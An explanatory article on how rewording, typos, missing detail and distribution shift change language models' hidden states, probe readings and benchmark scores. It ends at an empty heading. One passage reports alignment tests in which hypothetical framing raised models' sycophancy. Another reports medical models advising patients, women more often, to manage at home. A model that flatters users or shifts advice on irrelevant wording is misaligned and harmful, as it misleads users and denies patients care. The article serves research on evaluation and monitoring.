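# How wording, missing detail and unfamiliar input change what language models represent and predict

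## How predictions are made from a model's representation of text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini use one to generate replies. The model receives a text, called the prompt, computes a probability for every possible next piece, adds one piece and repeats. To compute the probabilities, it turns the text into one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and does a long calculation on them. These vectors are the model's representation of the text. Search engines and automatic content filters often use such vectors too.

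A model's output depends on a text's surface form (its exact words, spelling, order, format and language) as well as its meaning, though ideally it would depend only on meaning. A meaning-preserving change is an edit to the surface form, such as a paraphrase or a typo, that leaves the correct answer the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when its prompt is edited in this way. Predictions also go wrong when a prompt leaves out something needed, or when a text differs from the data used to train a classifier. The error may then come from the representation, the classifier that uses it, or the way the task was stated. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the prediction is calculated.

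### From text to hidden states

A model given the unfinished sentence "Ostriches bury their heads in the" first cuts it into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its fixed vocabulary. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives an example in which "Ostriches" becomes four tokens ("O", "str", "ich", "es") and "bury" becomes two ("b", "ury"). If the other four words are one token each, the model receives ten tokens. A misspelling can change both the number of tokens and the tokens themselves. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but the typo "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg".

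The embedding layer, a table with one vector per vocabulary item, then replaces each token with its vector. The vectors pass through a series of further layers, which do most of the computation. A model of the widely used Llama design, described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 of these layers and uses 4,096 numbers to represent each token at each layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A six-word sentence split into ten tokens therefore produces 320 hidden states in this model, or about 1.3 million numbers.

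Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step in a form that comes to this:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and the feed-forward update transforms each vector separately. In models of this kind, attention cannot use later tokens, so the hidden state for "bury" can draw on "Ostriches" but not on "heads". Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence, which is why the model predicts the next token from that position and why many experiments take their measurements there.

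### Three ways to read off a prediction

The model's own reading is the set of next-token probabilities. Its output layer turns the last token's final hidden state into one score, z, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If the vocabulary held only "sand", "ground" and "snow", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, softmax would give them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. In a multiple-choice test, an examiner can take whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the model's answer. A text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, is calculated from the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in it.

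Search works differently, because it has to compare whole texts. A text embedding model outputs one vector for a whole text. It usually computes a vector for every token and then pools them, for instance by averaging, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains. Developers train it so that texts with related meanings end up close together: "dog" should lie nearer to "cat" than "cat" does to "car", whatever the spelling suggests, in the illustration that *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) uses. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

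cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling every entry of one vector doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the angle. Some researchers report a distance instead. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure how tightly vectors cluster by first scaling each to length one. The distance between two scaled vectors is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This distance is 0 for the same direction and 2 for opposite directions. A search engine predicts by ranking documents from most to least similar to the query.

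The remaining way is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property, such as truth or likely correctness, from hidden states. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are cheap because the language model has already computed the hidden states in the course of its ordinary work. The commonest type is the logistic probe:

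p(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The probe's boundary is the set of points where w · h + b equals 0, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the language model, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, as in the probe formula of *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

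A probe and the output layer can give different answers from the same vector, so Ding and Zhang (2026) compare the two in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. When the model wrongly answers "yes", its hidden state may carry no signal for the right answer, or it may carry one that does not reach the output.

### A paraphrase that crosses a boundary

Suppose a shop wants to flag messages that ask for a refund, using a language model whose hidden states have two entries instead of thousands. The shop trains a logistic probe on messages in plain English, but its customers later begin to write formally. In the training data, refund requests sit at (2, 0) and all other messages at (−2, 0). Training gives weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0, so the decision boundary is the vertical axis.

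| Message | Refund request? | Hidden state | Old probe, w = (1, 0) | New probe, w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want my money back" | yes | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "Where is my parcel?" | no | (−2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "Kindly reverse the charge" | yes | (−1, 3) | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| "Kindly advise on my consignment" | no | (−1, −3) | 0.27 | 0.02 |

"Kindly reverse the charge" asks for the same thing as "I want my money back", but its vector lies on the other side of the old probe's boundary, so the probe's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.27 and the shop misses the request. The error comes from where the probe places that boundary, since the representation still contains the information needed to identify the request. The two formal messages differ in their second entry, which the old probe gives a weight of zero, and a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four messages correctly.

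If one number changed so that the formal parcel enquiry was also represented by (−1, 3), the old probe would still output 0.27 for both formal messages. But the two messages have different correct labels, and their shared vector would no longer contain the information needed to tell them apart, so any classifier using it, however complex, would have to treat them alike.

The old probe makes the same mistakes whether the model's representation has lost the information or the probe no longer fits the representation, so its mistakes cannot show which fault is present. The natural test is to train a new probe on labelled examples of the new kind of text and test it on more of that text. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) examines whether image classifiers fail because the network learned the wrong features or because it put a poor linear classifier on top of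 good ones. The test froze the features and retrained only the final layer on data that included the new setting. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same logic to language models. Under its criteria, the information is gone if newly trained probes also fail. It is intact if only the old probe fails and correcting the coordinates makes that probe work again.

Information is rarely "lost" in the strict sense, however, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of the kind described above, with randomly chosen starting weights and ordinary training, different prompts give different last-token hidden states with probability one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*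 (2025) notes that very coarse rounding, to 4 bits per number, can make vectors coincide. Without such rounding, every rewording moves the vector at least slightly, and in principle the vector still identifies the text.

In practice, saying that a hidden state has "lost" information means that a given kind of classifier cannot extract it from that state. For example, suppose "yes" texts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "no" texts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two entries is 1 for every "yes" text and −1 for every "no" text, so the information is fully present. But a logistic probe cannot extract it, because no straight line separates the two groups. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the term "usable information" for the part that a chosen family of classifiers can exploit. If the probe can be any function at all, then any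 two representations that correspond one to one are equally useful, as *Conditional probing* (2021) points out.

Results from a retrained probe can also mislead in two ways. The probe may do badly because the new texts contain less information, as when a message is cut off after "Kindly" and even a human reader couldn't interpret it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) distinguishes this from damage to the representation. A probe that is too flexible may instead do well by memorising its examples. To guard against this, Ding and Zhang train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and check that the first does clearly better.

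### Rewording, missing detail and unfamiliar data

Three kinds of disturbance can upset these readings.

Rewording changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning, such as asking "When does the pharmacy shut?" instead of "What time does the pharmacy close?" The correct answer stays the same, so if the model's answer changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

Improving the vectors or the probe cannot make up for detail missing from the question. If someone asks "What time does the pharmacy close?" in a town with four pharmacies, the answer depends on which one they mean, and they haven't specified it.

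Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a filter trained on short chat messages might be run on hundred-page documents. Kramár and colleagues treat this shift from short to long inputs as a central problem for probes. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution. The same change can be both a paraphrase and a distribution shift. The shop's formal messages were paraphrases to the customers, but they also differed from the data the probe was trained on.

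Researchers use the word "underspecified" both for prompts that lack detail and for a related problem in training. An underspecified prompt omits something needed, so several inconsistent answers would satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who writes instructions for a travel-advice chatbot and never mentions visas. An itinerary would comply with those instructions whether or not it reminded the traveller to get a visa. Because the detail is missing from the request, the person who wrote it can fix the problem by adding a sentence.

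Training is underspecified when models that behave differently on new data perform equally well on the training data and tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term this way in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and look for the problem by retraining the same system with different random starting values. The shop's probe has this problem. Every plain message has 0 as its second entry, so weights of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) give identical results on all the training data and on any test set of plain messages. On "Kindly reverse the charge" they give probabilities of 0.27, 0.88 and 0.02. A penalty on large weights would select (1, 0) because it is the shortest of the three, but its length is unrelated to how formal customers write. The shop needs training examples or tests that include formal messages, and the customer's message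 doesn't need rewriting.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch, where using a misleading cue improves scores on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helps on the training images, the classifier that scores best on them has to use it. When training is underspecified, a classifier that would work in the new setting can score as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

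### Scoring doubt and declining to answer

An uncertainty estimate is a score meant to flag these failures by being high when the model's answer is likely to be wrong. One simple version is 1 minus the probability that the model gave its answer. Another comes from a probe trained on hidden states to predict whether answers are correct. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines probes of this type. Such a probe is also a classifier with a boundary, so a shift in the data can cause errors in its predictions, as it did for the shop's classifier.

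The standard measure of how good these scores are is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUROC or, in some papers, AUC. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. For uncertainty estimates, the positive examples are the wrong answers, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines them. For example, if two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

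AUROC measures only how well a probe's scores rank the examples. The old probe gives the shop's two formal messages the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5, while the new probe's is 1. If a shift lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a filter with a fixed threshold could start missing every message it should catch. A good AUROC on new data therefore does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on earlier data still works.

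A threshold turns an uncertainty estimate into a decision. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, by saying so, asking a question or passing the case on. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, describes a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to replies that decline and then guess anyway. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count a reply as abstaining if it points out a problem with the question, but not if it answers the question exactly as written, with no caveat. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to determine which cases to pass on. The probe's score settles the case when it is very low or very high, and a larger, more expensive language model handles the cases in between. For the town with four pharmacies, the useful form of abstention is to ask which pharmacy the user means.

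## Benchmark scores when questions are reworded

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage it gets right. Most benchmarks ask each question in a single wording. If a model is sensitive to wording, its score depends partly on the wording used, and a lower-scoring model might outscore it if the same questions were reworded.

Even the layout of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. In 2023 Melanie Sclar, Yejin Choi and colleagues gave models the same tasks with different delimiters, spacing and capitals, so that "Question:" might become "QUESTION-". According to the summary *quantifying prompt format sensitivity*, such changes moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, by up to 76 percentage points on classification tasks. The effect was somewhat smaller in larger models. The 76-point change is an extreme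 case, so it doesn't show how much wording usually affects benchmark scores.

### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They put every question to the model in several versions and record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. These entries vary because some questions are harder than others, and also because the same question can get different results in different wordings. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two effects exactly:

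total variance = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question

The variance between questions reflects difficulty. The variance within a question reflects prompt sensitivity, which the team calls brittleness. An invented example with four questions shows the calculation:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within question |
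|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 (average) |

Entries of 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of p(1 − p), so the total variance here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question averages differ from the overall average by 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, so the mean squared difference is 0.125. The average variance within a question, which is the part due to wording, is also 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.25, and wording accounts for half of it, so the brittleness score is 50%.

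Accuracy is the same in all four wordings, but the model's result changes on half the questions. Comparing only the accuracies would miss this effect of rewording.

The brittleness score is a share, so it can rise without the model becoming less stable. If the model had answered question 4 correctly in every wording, the variance between questions would fall to 0.0625 and the score would rise to 67%, even with the same flips on questions 2 and 3. The score also includes random noise, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once and so could not separate variation between runs from the effect of wording. They therefore treat their figures as upper bounds.

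### What typos, padding and paraphrases do to scores

*Brittlebench* makes 15 kinds of changes to prompts. Six damage the words or spacing: typos, missing stop words such as "of" and "to", split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation and random runs of spaces. Three pad both ends of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or new lines, and three add material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. For the other three, OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrases the prompt.

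The team applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The main tests covered two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how many percentage points five of the models lost under five of the changes, averaged over the benchmarks, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

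| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Missing stop words | Runs of spaces | Quotation-mark padding | Paraphrase with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −2.7 |

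These figures come from the paper's October 2026 revision. The March version reported a largest drop of about 12%, on padded prompts that also contained worked examples. The revision raises the maximum to about 21%, but the team also changed how it scored the open models, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores, though GPT-5 lost about five points. Typos lowered every model's score, but the default setting gives each word a one-in-two chance of being picked for a typo, which is more typos than most people make. Even so, the altered questions nearly always remained answerable. A GPT-5 judge, which agreed with human experts' verdicts 94% of the time, checked 2,400 questions with typos, missing stop words, or split or merged words, and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

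Wording accounted for roughly half of the total variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA it accounted for over half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation: many models now have about the same knowledge of the material and differ mainly in how much noise affects them. Guessing is another possible cause on a test as hard as GPQA, since rewording a question can easily change a model's answer when it doesn't strongly favor one option.

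A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Any alteration counts towards that figure, even two neighbours swapping places, so it doesn't show how badly the rankings broke up. Spearman's rank correlation does:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the change in a model's rank and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, and one swap of neighbours among six models gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. With no worked examples in the prompt, splitting words gave an average of 0.88, about what two such swaps would give. Padding with new lines changed the rankings much more, giving 0.63.

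Letting a model reason in writing before it answers helped only slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.38 points to the most damaging word-level changes with reasoning and 2.79 without it. Changes also compound, with some pairs lowering Qwen3-8B's performance on MMLU by up to about 45%.

The largest losses came in writing code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, word-level damage cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damage into its programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was often right, but a computer can't run code with a space in the middle of a name. The drop therefore reflects how the model wrote its answers, not a failure to understand the problems.

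### When a synonym changes the question

The small effect of paraphrasing in *Brittlebench* seems to conflict with another large experiment. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks, changing either the words or the sentence structure. They used Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms. To change the structure, they used a grammar parser to identify which transformations a sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and Llama then applied one. Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 for changes of structure.

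Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammar, but their own example suggests that part of the drop may come from paraphrases that replaced technical terms. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The paraphrase changed the right option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Goal-setting", to "Objective-establishing". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned that name might hesitate over the replacement too. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep domain-specific terms, but it evidently didn't always do so, and the paper reports no human check of the results. In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, human raters gave about 98% of the paraphrases one of the top two marks on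 a five-point scale.

Technical terms do seem to matter. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and identified two features that keep performance stable, domain-specific terminology and explicit instructions. The second fits with evidence, covered later, that vague prompts increase measured sensitivity.

On MMLU, larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. Lost terminology could help explain this, because removing the name of Maslow's theory wouldn't hurt a model that hadn't learned it. The smallest models also scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had few points to lose. On the other two benchmarks, SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (clinical cases), larger models tended to lose less.

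Scores can drop a lot without changing how models rank. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After the synonym changes, τ on MMLU was 0.98, so only two or three of the 253 possible pairs switched order, because nearly all the models' scores had fallen together. Changes of sentence structure on SQuAD lowered scores less but gave a τ of 0.87, or about 16 switched pairs. Someone choosing between models would care more about those 16 pairs than about the larger drop on MMLU.

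### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer and still lose the point because the scoring program doesn't accept its wording. The SQuAD results show this on a small scale. Rewording with synonyms lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 5.1 points when its answer had to match the reference exactly, but by only 1.9 points under a measure that gives credit for similar meaning.

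In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most reported prompt sensitivity arises in this way. They wrote 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks and tested seven models. The templates changed the instructions and the option labels but not the questions. The conventional way to score multiple-choice tests was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the options. Hua and colleagues then had the models write out their answers and asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each one matched the correct answer.

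On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point. One likely reason is that some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A scorer that checks the probability of "A" or "B" at the start of the reply would miss the choice at the end of that sentence.

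Rankings of the same four open models also became steadier. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 for GPQA includes three commercial models, which are probably easier to tell apart from the rest.

Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change, as in the invented example above. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. This means that on nearly half the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right, although Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. The criterion is strict, since one different result out of 12 is enough to fail it,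 but the instability remains even when humans score the answers.

*Brittlebench* offers a further test, because its scoring changed between its two versions. The March version scored open models by the probabilities of the options, the method Hua and colleagues criticise. The revision let models reason freely and then put their answer inside a tag for a program to read. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 81.5%, so the old method had badly underestimated it. The new scoring did not reduce the damage from typos and spacing, as it should have if the old method had also caused that damage. The average loss over the six word-level changes rose from 2.0 to 2.5 points for Qwen3-32B and from 3.4 to 3.8 for Llama 3.3 70B.

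Some of the padding results look much more like a scoring problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Most of these tests offer four options, so random guessing would score about twice as high. Many of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Typos lowered GPT-5's score by more than nine points, which is harder to explain as a scoring problem. GPT-5 only had to reply with a letter, and quotation marks lowered its score by less than a point, so the program could evidently read its replies.

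Hua and colleagues are therefore largely right about the huge differences in benchmark scores between templates. They never altered the questions, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when the question itself contains errors.

Scoring by probability is sometimes the more stable method. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied only the format of prompts. The scores of all eight open models they tested varied less when the program picked the most probable option than when the model wrote out an answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with written answers. But they accepted a written answer only if it matched the reference exactly after some tidying. Hua and colleagues blame this kind of rigid matching, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

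### Medical advice and alignment tests

A change in a benchmark score doesn't show which kinds of error became more common. This matters in medicine, because wrongly telling a sick patient to stay at home is usually worse than arranging an unnecessary appointment. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examined how the style of patients' messages affects the treatment models recommend. The study altered thousands of patient notes in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, swapped or missing gender markers, uncertain language and colourful language, while preserving clinical details such as medication and earlier diagnoses. Many of the changes imitated how particular groups of patients write. For instance, typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little experience of technology.

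The team tested four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller one built for medical use. Each had to decide whether the patient should manage at home, come to a clinic, or receive a resource such as a lab test. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that all nine kinds of change made the models recommend managing at home more often, by 7 to 9 percent. Colourful language, such as slang or dramatic expressions, had the largest effect. Errors were about 7 percent more common when the patient was a woman, and the models also told women to manage at home more often, even after the researchers had taken every gender cue out of the notes.

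The nine changes may not all preserve meaning. For example, a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom may be giving the doctor information about it. However, the team reports that in follow-up work the same changes didn't affect human clinicians' accuracy, which makes the models' shift towards recommending less care hard to defend. A benchmark that reported only overall accuracy could easily miss this shift.

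Wording could also affect alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the evidence is thin. In a five-day project in mid-2026, a small team reworded prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and gave them to 14 models. The effects were mostly inconsistent across models and tests. Presenting a request as hypothetical raised sycophancy scores fairly consistently, and more so in weaker models, though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that trend. A hypothetical framing also arguably changes what the user is asking.

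The project used only two or three base prompts per test, far too few for general conclusions. The team ran each original prompt 20 times, one advantage over *Brittlebench* because it let them compare the effect of rewording with the variation between identical runs. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than that variation.

### Which remedies work for format changes

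Seleznyov and colleagues also compared methods for making models less sensitive to format, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their baseline was a prompt with two worked examples. For each task, they measured the spread, or the gap between the best and worst accuracy over ten formats, and tested whether each method reduced it by a statistically significant amount.

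The most successful remedy, batch calibration, reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. It corrects for a format that pushes the model towards one answer regardless of the question:

adjusted score for an answer = its log-probability for this question − its average log-probability over a batch of questions

Suppose that under one format the average log-probability is −0.2 for "yes" and −1.8 for "no". On a particular question the model gives −0.6 to "yes" and −0.8 to "no", so its uncorrected answer is "yes". Subtracting the averages gives adjusted scores of −0.4 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". The answer changes to "no" because the model's preference for "yes" is much weaker on this question than it usually is under this format.

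Calibration changes only the final probabilities, not the hidden states, so its success suggests that part of the damage from formatting comes from how the model turns its representation into an answer. The shop's refund probe would have a similar fault if its weights were right but its bias b were wrong.

Batch calibration assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly balanced. If 90% of them are "yes", it treats a justified preference for "yes" as a bias and corrects for it. When the team built test sets with that imbalance, the method's performance fell more than that of any other remedy.

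Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples in many formats using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread shrank significantly on only one of the eight models. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to the same question in different formats lowered accuracy and increased the spread, compared with fine-tuning without it. Sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalises answers whose probabilities change when random tokens replace parts of the prompt, ranked last of the five methods on average, behind the baseline.

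Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, since one bad format could pull down the average. A majority vote is less vulnerable to this, and it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. The team tried it on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 with ten of the tasks. Even without voting, these larger models had average spreads of only 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, though the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting cut the average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. It requires a separate run of the model for every format, but the agreement between runs can also serve as a confidence score.

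## What rewording does to hidden states

Benchmark scores show that rewording a prompt changes a model's answers, and Liu and Chu offer an explanation based on hidden states. They derive a limit on how much a rewording can change the probability of the next token. They argue that this limit is large because the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning move apart as the model processes them. Their derivation holds for small changes, but whether the hidden states of paraphrases move apart depends heavily on how one measures distance.

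### A limit on the change in probability

Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt at some layer and h₁ the hidden state for the reworded one. Let f(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when it continues from h. The gradient g is the list of slopes of f at h₀, one for each entry of the vector. A first-order Taylor expansion treats f as a flat slope near h₀:

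f(h₁) − f(h₀) = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder

When the two vectors are close, the remainder is tiny, because it shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Liu and Chu therefore drop it. The dot product that is left equals the length of g times the length of the shift times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine can't be larger than 1 or smaller than −1, which gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

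|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The right-hand side is the limit. It multiplies how steeply the prediction responds to the hidden state by how far the rewording moves that state. In an invented example with two-entry vectors, suppose that g is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, and that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 80%. Three rewordings each move the hidden state by a distance of 5:

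| Shift, h₁ − h₀ | Distance | Limit | Change in log probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 80% |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 40% |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 7% |

All three have the same limit, but one leaves the prediction unchanged and another ruins it, because the effect depends on how much of the shift lies along the gradient. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so even when the limit is high, a shift unrelated to the gradient would likely change the prediction by only a small fraction of that limit.

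### Distances in 11 small models

Liu and Chu took 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and put every question into 12 templates. They ran the prompts through 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, on ARC-Challenge, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not by enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose with depth, as it did in all 11 models.

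They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier in which the representations of same-class pictures moved closer together over the first three of its four stages. The classifier scored better when these clusters were tighter. They conclude that language models instead disperse prompts that mean the same thing.

They also compared kinds of edit. The gradient is the same for every edit to a given prompt, so the edit that moves the hidden state furthest has the highest limit. Moving the answering instructions from the end of the template to the start had a larger effect in every model than a small change such as adding "now" and dropping "correct". Among edits to one, two or three words of the prompt itself, typos usually moved the hidden state most, followed by formatting slips such as doubled spaces, and then paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, too, typos reduced most models' accuracy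 more than paraphrases did. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, which typos disrupt more than paraphrases do.

The paper's main text says that misplaced words raise the limit more than swapping one word for a near-synonym, such as "smart" for "helpful". An appendix contradicts this, saying that the swap has the larger effect in all cases.

Within a model family, the limit was higher for models with a higher PromptSensiScore. This score is the share of template pairs where the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. But each family has only two or three models, so this is weak evidence.

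Liu and Chu tested the explanation more directly by intervening on the hidden states. They ran one version of a prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from the other version, and let the model finish. This sets the distance between the two states at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the two versions originally differed by 2.49 in log probability, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73. The difference shrank in every model and on every benchmark, and it always shrank more when the state was replaced at a later layer.

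The difference never reached 0 in Qwen1.5-4B, probably because the intervention replaced only the last token's vector. The other tokens' vectors would still have held information about the original wording, and later layers could use that information. At a quarter of the depth, two-thirds of the difference remained.

The result confirms that the hidden state carries the effect of rewording to the output. This is almost guaranteed near the end of the network, where the last token's vector alone determines the prediction. But copying the whole vector changes both its direction and the distance, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A sharper test would copy only the part of the shift at right angles to the gradient, which would normally remove most of the distance. If the outputs still differed as much as before, distance would not be the cause.

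### Longer vectors or different directions

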